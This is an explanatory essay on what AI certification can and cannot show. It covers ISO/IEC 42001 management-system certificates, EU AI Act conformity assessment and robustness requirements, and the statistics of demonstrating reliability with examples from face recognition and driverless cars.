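# Testing and certification of AI systems: what a certificate can show about robustness and reliability, and when certification becomes rent seeking

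## What a certificate for an AI system claims

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. It includes laboratory tests, inspections, audits and signed declarations, and most people know it from the marks on plugs and toys. In certification, an independent organisation does the checking and issues a certificate. Certifiers began offering certificates for AI in about 2024, and companies that sell AI systems now present these certificates to customers and regulators as grounds for trust.

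Facewatch, a British company that runs live face recognition for shops, obtained such a certificate in June 2026. Its system compares the faces of people entering a store with a watchlist of people linked to earlier offences, and alerts staff when it finds a match. *Facewatch wins AI certification for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reports that more than 125 retailers use the service and that Facewatch counted over 500,000 alerts in 2025. The audit firm Tempo Audits assessed the company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and by Facewatch's account found no major or minor nonconformities.

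A retailer may conclude from this that Facewatch has procedures for assessing risks, monitoring its system and keeping people in charge of it, and that an outside auditor examined those procedures and found them in order. The retailer may not conclude anything about how often the system flags the wrong person. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on errors, and no error rate appears in Tarre's account of the certificate. (The company's chief executive described it fairly enough, as evidence of an "independently audited governance framework".)

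Shoppers care about the error rate. Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft* relays a Guardian investigation in which people described being thrown out of shops or followed around them after being misidentified. It also gives Facewatch's figures of 99.98 per cent accuracy and over 50,000 alerts in one month.

### The parts of a complete claim

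The 99.98 per cent is hard to use because it comes without a denominator. The remaining 0.02 per cent could be a share of alerts or of all the faces scanned. In a month with 50,000 alerts, the first reading means about ten mistakes. If the cameras scan, say, 20 million faces in that month, the second could mean 4,000 false alerts, or about one alert in twelve.

A claim a buyer can use has six parts. The table compares an invented claim about a face recognition product with what the Facewatch certificate covers.

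| Part | A complete performance claim (invented figures) | The Facewatch certificate |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Matching software 4.2, with named cameras and settings | The company's AI management system |
| Property | Share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags | Conformity with ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
| Operational domain (conditions of use) | Indoor shop entrances, watchlist of up to 10,000 faces | A live face recognition service for UK retailers |
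| Threshold | At most 1 person in 10,000 | The requirements of the standard |
| Statistical confidence | 95 per cent | None; auditors sample the firm's records and practices |
| Until when | Twelve months, or the next software change | For this standard, usually three years |

Any test uses a sample, so a poor system can pass by luck. A statistical confidence of 95 per cent means that a system worse than the stated limit would pass at most one time in twenty.

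The settings matter as much as the version number. A face recognition system scores the similarity of two faces and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people who are on the watchlist. A supplier can therefore meet almost any limit on false alerts by setting the threshold so high that the system reports almost no matches. To be useful, a certificate has to specify the threshold and state the rates of both kinds of error at that setting.

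An expiry date means something different on a firm's certificate than on a product's, because the firm may replace its model many times before the certificate expires. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* describes the usual cycle for a firm. A first audit stage reviews the firm's methods and governance, and a second reviews how these operate in practice. Surveillance audits follow, with full recertification every three years.

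### From the standard to the accreditation body

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issues it, and most buyers have never heard of that organisation. The conformity assessment system therefore uses a chain of checks, each governed by a standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 family. (ISO and IEC are the two international bodies that write most such standards.) *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes the chain in levels, from the thing being assessed up to the body that vouches for the assessors.

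Product certification starts with a standard that lists requirements. A test laboratory, working under ISO/IEC 17025, measures whether the product meets them. A certification body, working under ISO/IEC 17065, reviews the laboratory's results along with any inspections and decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body, working under ISO/IEC 17011, checks that the laboratory and the certification body are competent and impartial. In *AI Certification*, Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes of DAkkS, the German accreditation body, apply this scheme to AI. They say a laboratory or inspector can examine the dataset, model, software and hardware separately, an auditor can examine the organisation, and certification under ISO/IEC 17065 covers the whole system.

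The certification chain for a management system does not require a laboratory. When Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it named each link: the standard, the certifier Schellman, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which had accredited Schellman. Management-system certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, since July 2025, the AI supplement ISO/IEC 42006.

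Accreditation involves some real checking. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* describes assessors who watch the certifier carry out an audit and review its procedures, and who repeat these checks every year. Accreditation applies to one standard at a time. The British accreditation body, UKAS, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the certifier BSI. For Tempo Audits, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) listed only ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. That schedule is fourteen months older than the Facewatch certificate, and UKAS may well have extended it since, so it can't show whether accreditation covered that certificate. A careful buyer would look up the current schedule.

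The maker of an AI system, its buyer or an independent certifier can assess it. In self-assessment, the maker tests its own product and signs a declaration. The maker knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a good result. A buyer who checks the system before purchase wants the truth, but often lacks the skill or access to the model. Kuch and Kirmes explain that ISO/IEC 17000 reserves the word "certification" for assessment by an independent body. The EU's AI Act uses both self-assessment and outside assessment, depending on the system.

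A certification body's independence is limited because its revenue comes from the clients it certifies, which ISO (2015) calls a potential threat to impartiality in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The AI supplement from ISO (2025) keeps this payment arrangement but removes some related conflicts. It bars a certifier from selling the same client advice on AI management, information security or risk, running the client's internal audits, or outsourcing the certification work.

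ISO holds the client, not the certifier, responsible for results. It also says that an audit cannot guarantee full conformity because it only samples the organisation's system. The AI supplement requires certifiers to carry insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. ISO specifies that this covers damage from a client's organisational failure to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

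### Certified firms and certified products

A product certificate covers the properties of a particular system, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself. According to ISO, the latter demonstrates that the management system conforms to the standard, can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives", and is operating effectively. Because the organisation writes its own policy and objectives, two face recognition companies could correctly hold the same certificate even if one aims for a tenth of the other's false alerts.

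The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by an international expert group, found that AI management standards focus on how firms make and carry out decisions but give little direction on whether the aim should be safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group thought governments should give that direction, because standards committees lack the authority to do so.

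Certifiers warn against reading a management system certificate as a product certificate. ISO requires every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to carry a notice that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, tells clients that their mark covers "your management system, not your products".

The announcements that buyers read describe certificates more loosely. ServiceNow, a business software company, tells customers about the benefits of "certified AI services", but limits the certificate to the management system in a footnote. IBM went further and wrote that its certification "validates that IBM Granite aligns with internationally recognized best practices", Granite being a family of models. Salesforce announced "ISO 42001 accreditation" for three named products, although the standard covers management systems rather than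 products, and companies are certified to it rather than accredited. The trade press also introduces errors. Biometric Update's headline *Corsight first in facial recognition certified to ISO AI explainability standard* describes a standard for managing AI as one for explaining it.

Sellers gain from the confusion, but it also has an innocent cause. A management-system certificate has to state which activities it covers, and for an AI company that means naming its products. The product name then appears beside the name of an international standard, and a purchasing officer with many suppliers to vet is unlikely to study the footnote. Product certificates that would make the contrast visible are also scarce. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, the face recognition company Corsight has one, a BSI mark that rests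 partly on tests with controlled datasets, as well as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

There is still a serious case for certifying the firm. Kuch and Kirmes argue that when a model is too complex to predict well and no agreed tests for it exist, a management system at least lets the firm monitor the conditions of use and control some of the model's inputs and outputs. They call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available". Medical devices offer a precedent. According to CEN-CENELEC, European assessors used to insist on examining the whole quality system of companies that make medical software, because nobody can test software exhaustively.

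That reasoning supports examining the process as well as the product, but not the process alone. Exhaustive testing is impractical, but a large enough sample of the relevant population is sufficient to test a claim that a system wrongly flags at most one person in 10,000. A firm can also follow all its written procedures and still ship a poor model, and the firm and its auditor may not notice unless someone measures the model's performance.

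### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

Even a product certificate can mislead a reader who mistakes one property for another. Suppose a camera system at a shop door decides whether each visitor is on a watchlist, and in a trial with 10,000 visitors it decides correctly 9,990 times. Its accuracy, the share of correct decisions in the trial, is 99.9 per cent.

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. If errors are independent, the chance that this system gets through 100 visitors without a mistake is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. For a day with 1,000 visitors it is about 37 per cent, so the shop should expect a mistake on most days even though the system is 99.9 per cent accurate.

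Robustness is how well the system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings vary, by accident or by attack. If scarves and low sun through the door cut accuracy from 99.9 to 97 per cent in winter, the shop's mistakes rise from one a day to thirty. A rival system that scores 99.5 per cent in the trial and 99.4 per cent in winter has a lower trial score but makes only five or six mistakes a day all year, and many shops would prefer it. A robustness claim has to define the changes it covers, called its perturbation set, because a system that copes with scarves may fail against someone who wears patterned glasses designed to fool it.

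The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. If staff put an innocent customer on the watchlist, the system will flag that customer at every visit, even though the matching software correctly identifies the face each time. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) reports that some people in the Facewatch cases were wrongly linked to an alleged past incident and that store staff had misidentified others, errors that certifying the matching software would not have prevented.

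### Where learned systems strain the model

Conformity assessment was developed for products whose correct behaviour an engineer can write down. A pressure valve, for example, must open at ten bar, and a laboratory can check that it does. Nobody can write down a rule for identifying the person in every possible image, so developers train a model on examples, and testers have to rely on examples too. Kuch and Kirmes consider the general procedures of certification ready for AI, but they concede that the field still needs a threshold for calling a model "robust" and a standard method of testing for it. Without these, two laboratories can test the same model competently and reach opposite verdicts.

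Updates also complicate certification because test results apply only to the version tested. A valve stays as it was made, whereas a developer may retrain a model every few weeks. A certifier can demand a new test each time, which costs money and delays repairs, or accept a rule about which changes are small enough to ignore. That rule is hard to write for a learned system because a short retraining run can alter behaviour on inputs that no one thought to recheck. Management-system certificates handle updates more easily because an auditor who has examined how the firm controls changes does not have to return for each one.

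The behaviour of a learned system also depends on the data and the setting, which other parties often control. One company trains the face recognition model, another builds the alert service, and a shop installs the camera, adds names to the watchlist and tells a guard what to do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group found no settled account of who is responsible for what in such layered systems, or of whom an auditor should ask to verify a given claim. ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025) deals with part of the problem by having the audit identify whether the client is a provider, a developer or a user of AI, but a certificate for the provider still does not cover what the guard does.

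Any certificate for an AI system raises two questions. The technical question is whether tests or proofs of a practical size can show that a system with no complete specification is reliable and robust where people will use it. The other is whether the certifier will report the result truthfully and charge only for the work of checking, given that its client pays it and buyers can seldom detect its mistakes. Part of its fee may be what economists call a rent, here meaning income the certifier collects because clients cannot do without its signature.

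## What laws and standards ask to be shown

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 as the first comprehensive law on AI. From December 2027 the Act will oblige many companies to show that their systems are accurate and robust before they sell them in Europe. The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. (The shop, hospital or employer that uses the system is the deployer.)

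How much a provider must show depends on what the system is for. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, sets no rules for most AI and keeps its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting CVs, judging credit applications and identifying people at a distance. Annex I lists products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI used as a safety component in one of these products can also be high-risk. Facewatch serves British shops, where the Act does not apply, but the same service in an EU shop would be high-risk because it identifies people at a distance.

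### An "appropriate" level

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout its life. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that the system should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers should also protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make the model fail), but none of these requirements has a numerical threshold.

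The Act's preamble gives some guidance on the word "appropriate". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". These two criteria can conflict. Suppose every face recognition product on the market flags too many innocent people in dim doorways. A provider could match the state of the art and still sell a product unfit for use there. One regulator could cite the recital to refuse the product because it is unfit for its purpose, while another could cite it to allow the product because no competitor does better.

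The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a claim that buyers can use. But Article 15 doesn't list any metrics, so the provider makes the first choice. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) uses shoplifter detection to explain why this choice matters. In its example, a shop may put up with false alerts if the system catches most thieves, so it may care more about recall (the share of thieves caught) than precision (the share of alerts that are correct). A provider that thinks the same way will advertise its system's recall. Shoppers whom staff followed around the store because of false alerts would have chosen precision, but they never see the instructions.

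### Who needs an outside assessor

Annex III of the EU AI Act has eight areas, and in seven of them the provider assesses its own system. An employer can therefore buy software that rejects job applicants, or a bank software that refuses loans, without anyone outside the supplier having examined it. In the eighth area, biometrics, Article 43 may require the provider to use a notified body, which is a certification body that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments under EU law.

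| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | A notified body; the provider may do it instead if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, such as education, hiring and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
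| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product's own safety law requires; most of the AI Act does not apply directly | Varies; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

A biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards may either assess itself or use a notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and following one gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance. The provider has the same choice if it has applied common specifications, which the Commission can write as a substitute. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body.

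This rule makes sense if the standard leaves little to judgement. A provider that follows a fixed test procedure with a fixed pass mark has few chances to bias the result in its favour, and a regulator can repeat the test later. If the standard lets the provider pick the conditions and the pass mark, self-assessment amounts to the provider's opinion of its own product. The rule also makes certifiers' income depend on the progress of standards committees, because every biometric provider must hire a certifier until a usable standard appears, and any of them can choose self-assessment afterwards.

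The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarified that adding AI to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to hire a notified body. Where a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, they may still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess the AI as well, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

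A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose which one. Article 43 makes an exception for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which a public market surveillance authority assesses. The 2026 amendment added another exception, for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. The Commission assigns the assessment of these systems to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly. This arrangement covers few systems, chiefly biometric ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform. But it stops the provider from shopping around for a lenient assessor, which the ordinary procedure allows.

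### What the assessor examines

Self-assessment follows Annex VI, which the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence breaks down into three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that its design, development and monitoring processes match the documentation. These are all checks on documents and procedures. The provider's test results belong in the documentation, so the strength of the self-assessment depends on tests that the annex does not describe.

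Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body checks much of the same material. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management system. It can ask the provider for further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If they do, it does not have to measure anything, whereas in ordinary product certification a laboratory measures the product. A company could therefore in principle obtain a certificate for a face recognition system that nobody outside the company has tested.

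Article 43 also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The provider can therefore retrain its model on a schedule without a new assessment each time. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the provider being able to predict what retraining will do.

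A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the rules take effect may keep selling that model without assessment until it significantly changes the design. A face recognition product that reaches EU shops in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years, and its maker would have a reason to delay any improvement big enough to count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

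### Deadlines without standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. They cited the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

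*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal to postpone the rules until after it had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready. The rules would then have applied six months later for Annex III and twelve months later for Annex I, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will take effect in December 2027 whether or not a robustness standard is finished.

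Only one harmonised standard exists so far, EN 18286:2026. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers AI providers' quality management systems, so it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a product test.

Companies cannot use EN 18286 to self-assess biometric systems either, because it covers the quality management system required by Article 17, while Article 43 refers to standards for the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If the high-risk rules applied today, every company launching live face recognition in the EU would have to use a notified body, and member states have been slow to designate these bodies.

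Work on robustness is much less advanced. When Tamponi and colleagues reviewed it in 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which surveys ways to assess neural networks. Because it is a technical report and is not cited in the Official Journal, it creates no presumption of compliance. The second part of the series, on formal methods (mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour), existed internationally, but CEN and CENELEC had not adopted it. A third part, on deliberate attacks and on data unlike the training data, was still being planned, as were specifications for computer vision and language models and a general framework for trustworthy AI that would cover robustness among other topics.

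A year later, European Parliament Research lists every standard except the one on quality management as still under development. The drafting is also hard for outsiders to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Robustness of what, and to what

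Late standards do more harm because engineers and regulators do not already agree on what robustness means. The European technical report, as Tamponi and colleagues summarise it, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system can do that. For example, a camera captures nothing in the dark, and no face matcher can identify a shopper wearing a full-face motorcycle helmet.

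A softer definition, that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, also has a problem because it doesn't specify which changes count as small or which output has to stay stable. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes that a provider answer two questions before testing. "Robustness of what" identifies the performance measure that has to hold up, and "robustness to what" identifies the set of perturbations. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

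The paper illustrates this by comparing two studies of medical images. Both used the same broad class of neural network and measured how well it separated diseased from healthy cases before and after a change. In the first, on tissue slides from kidney cancer patients, the change was deliberate tampering. The researchers tried six attack methods at three strengths each and counted how often they succeeded. In the second, on chest X-rays with signs of tuberculosis, the change was a different population. The network learned from images taken at a hospital in Shenzhen and then classified American ones.

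Both teams could fairly call their work a robustness test, but a network might pass either test and fail the other. If a standard required only that providers "test for robustness", a face recognition company could comply on paper by adding digital noise to passport photos and reporting that accuracy barely changed, without ever testing faces partly covered by a scarf or lit by low winter sun. Tamponi and colleagues fear such superficial compliance, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the same provisions.

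*Lost in Vagueness* proposes layered standards. A general standard would set the principles and vocabulary, and standards for each field would list the perturbations that matter there. Because written standards go out of date quickly, the standards organisations would also maintain a repository of current tests and benchmarks that providers could contribute to.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for concrete, verifiable specifications, or at least for a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them. Its research centre, however, prefers a small number of general standards that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible for standards to be both general and prescriptive, and for robustness they are probably right. But they wrote before the key standards were finished, so the final texts may be more specific than they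 expected.

### Whether the law should name a failure rate

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act sets no maximum failure rate. Critics see this as the basic defect of such frameworks. Without a limit, a provider cannot know when its system is good enough, and an assessor has no firm basis for refusing a certificate. An assessor whose client can switch to another assessor is then likely to accept whatever the client offers.

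The usual reply is that one number cannot suit every use. An error rate of one in a hundred is a minor nuisance when a classifier routes customer emails, but dangerous when a device calculates drug doses. Even within face recognition, a wrong alert does little harm if a guard checks it, but a great deal if a door locks and the police arrive. Tamponi and colleagues make the same point about robustness, arguing that how far performance may drop depends on the risks in the setting where people use the system.

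This is a good argument against writing a single number into the AI Act, but not against setting numbers in the standards for particular uses. A committee could limit how often a system may wrongly flag people at shop entrances, for stated lighting, cameras and watchlist sizes, without deciding anything about tumour detection. Or the law could let the provider set the limit but require it to state the failure rate, test conditions and statistical confidence, as some proposals for statistical certificates would. This would be a modest extension of Article 15, which already requires providers to declare accuracy levels.

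The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary and sets no numerical threshold. It recommends that organisations measure validity, reliability and robustness, but lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. A company can use the framework to organise its testing, and a customer can ask for it in a contract, but NIST does not certify anyone against it.

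China has come closer to setting numerical requirements, at least for chatbots. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. TC260-003, a technical document issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024, set pass marks for the assessment. Testers put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. These limits concern what a chatbot writes, including political content that the state forbids, so meeting them shows little about reliability in the engineering sense. But by limiting itself to one kind of system and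 one kind of failure, the committee was able to set a sample size and a pass mark.

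## How much testing a reliability claim needs

China's chatbot testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, which is plenty to check whether 90 per cent of its answers are acceptable. But 1,000 trials are far too few to check whether a face recognition system wrongly flags at most 1 shopper in 10,000, because a system with ten times that error rate would still have more than a one-in-three chance of wrongly flagging none of 1,000 shoppers.

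### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is slightly less than e^(−pn). If a tester wants a system at the limit to pass with a probability of at most α, then e^(−pn) must be no larger than α, which gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996. Statisticians round this to 3 and call the result, n = 3/p, the rule of three. The test has to be long enough that a system at the limit would fail three times on average. If the tested system doesn't fail, luck is an unlikely explanation.

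| Limit on failures | Confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 95 per cent | About 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | 95 per cent | About 30,000 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | 99 per cent | About 46,000 trials |
| 1 in a billion hours | 99 per cent | About 4.6 billion hours |

Raising the required confidence from 95 to 99 per cent makes a test about 50 per cent longer, while cutting the allowed failure rate to a tenth makes it ten times as long.

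A test that allows no failures can reject a system that is well within the required limit. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, a system that averages one in 10,000 is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A longer test can allow some failures and still give the same confidence. With about 7,800 trials and up to three failures allowed, the same system would pass 99 per cent of the time. The tester has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, or a supplier could keep extending the test until the system passed.

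The formula does not determine what failure rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set that rate and the operational domain. A tester would then compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to the model's internals.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Regulators ask for no more than roughly one failure per billion hours in aircraft. Showing that rate with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years on a single copy. At NASA, Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a control system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers would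 expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

They then examined whether engineers could shorten testing by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs show up early, so the remaining ones take much longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

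Redundancy doesn't shorten the testing a system needs. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a tester has to watch the combined system for as long as a single program. A guard who checks face recognition alerts may not fail independently of the software either, since a lookalike who fools the software may well fool the guard.

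Faster testing helps more. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day could reach the target in about 16 months if a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. They thought this was of little use for flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second, but it suits many AI systems. For example, a laboratory can run a face matcher far faster than shoppers walk through a door. It will have more trouble finding enough suitable images of people whose identities it knows.

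Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure should put the chance of another s hours without failure at t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

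One suggestion is to design the software's surroundings so that nobody needs ultra-high reliability from it. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume better than one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, a level that a laboratory can test with 30,000 failure-free demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

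### Driverless miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. On American roads, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

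No fleet can count on a perfect record, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles are needed when some deaths are expected. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20 per cent takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that driverless cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, if a fleet that is that much safer is to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

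When they wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had passed 270 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

This does not show that the fatality question is nearly settled. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died, and Waymo publishes deaths and serious injuries as one combined figure. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 is an average over all American roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles. Waymo compares its cars only with human drivers on surface streets in a few cities.

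The evidence on injuries is much stronger. According to Waymo figures cited by Sataua, its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Waymo's breakdown of its first 220.6 million miles implies about 3 such serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

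An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also supports this. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

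A test also needs a rule about what counts as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a death like this could end a zero-failure test even though another car hit him first. Leaving out such deaths might be fair, but only if the tester also leaves them out of the figures for human drivers.

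### Repeated faces and repeated attempts

Test data seldom consist of independent trials. Suppose a laboratory tests a face matcher on 10,000 images, 100 each of 100 people. If the system struggles with one photograph of a person, it probably struggles with others. The within-person correlation, ρ, is 0 if images of the same person behave like images of strangers and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With n images in total and m per person, the effective sample size is

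n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 10,000 images count as about 917 independent ones. A test with no failures then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 3,300.

Strictly, this formula describes the precision of an average, but it is also a reasonable guide to a test with no failures. Suppose 3 per cent of people are difficult for the system, which fails on one in ten photographs of them and never on photographs of anyone else. Its overall failure rate is then 0.3 per cent. A random sample of 100 people has about a 5 per cent chance of including none of the difficult ones, in which case the system passes no matter how many photographs the laboratory takes. With ρ = 0.1, even a million images of 100 people are worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones, while two images each of 5,000 people are worth about 9,100.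 The laboratory can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so it needs data from earlier or harder tests.

Retries weaken the bound even if every trial is independent. A bad system with a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of passing at least once in ten, and the buyer sees only the pass. Even an honest maker may adjust the model after each failure, believe it has fixed the problem and try again, perhaps at another laboratory.

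If a certifier allows ten attempts and wants to keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5 per cent, it can limit the chance on each attempt to 0.5 per cent. Testing a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 then takes about 5,300 trials instead of 3,000, which is a modest increase. It is harder to know how many attempts were made, so makers would have to register each test before seeing the result. The laboratory also needs new images for each attempt, because a maker who has seen the old ones can tune the model until it passes.

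### Groups, new conditions and new software

A low average failure rate can hide a high rate for some people. If a system scans 30,000 shoppers without a false alert and 5 per cent of them belong to a particular group, the test contains only 1,500 trials for that group and supports an upper limit of 1 in 500 on its false alert rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 for each of ten groups requires 30,000 trials per group without a false alert, or 300,000 in all.

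Waymo's figures for individual cities have the same problem. The company lists 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same 5.4 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 29 per cent chance of having none. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, which is strong evidence that it is safer than human drivers there, because they would have had nearly eight over the same 52 million miles. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix to 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was too small to support much of a conclusion.

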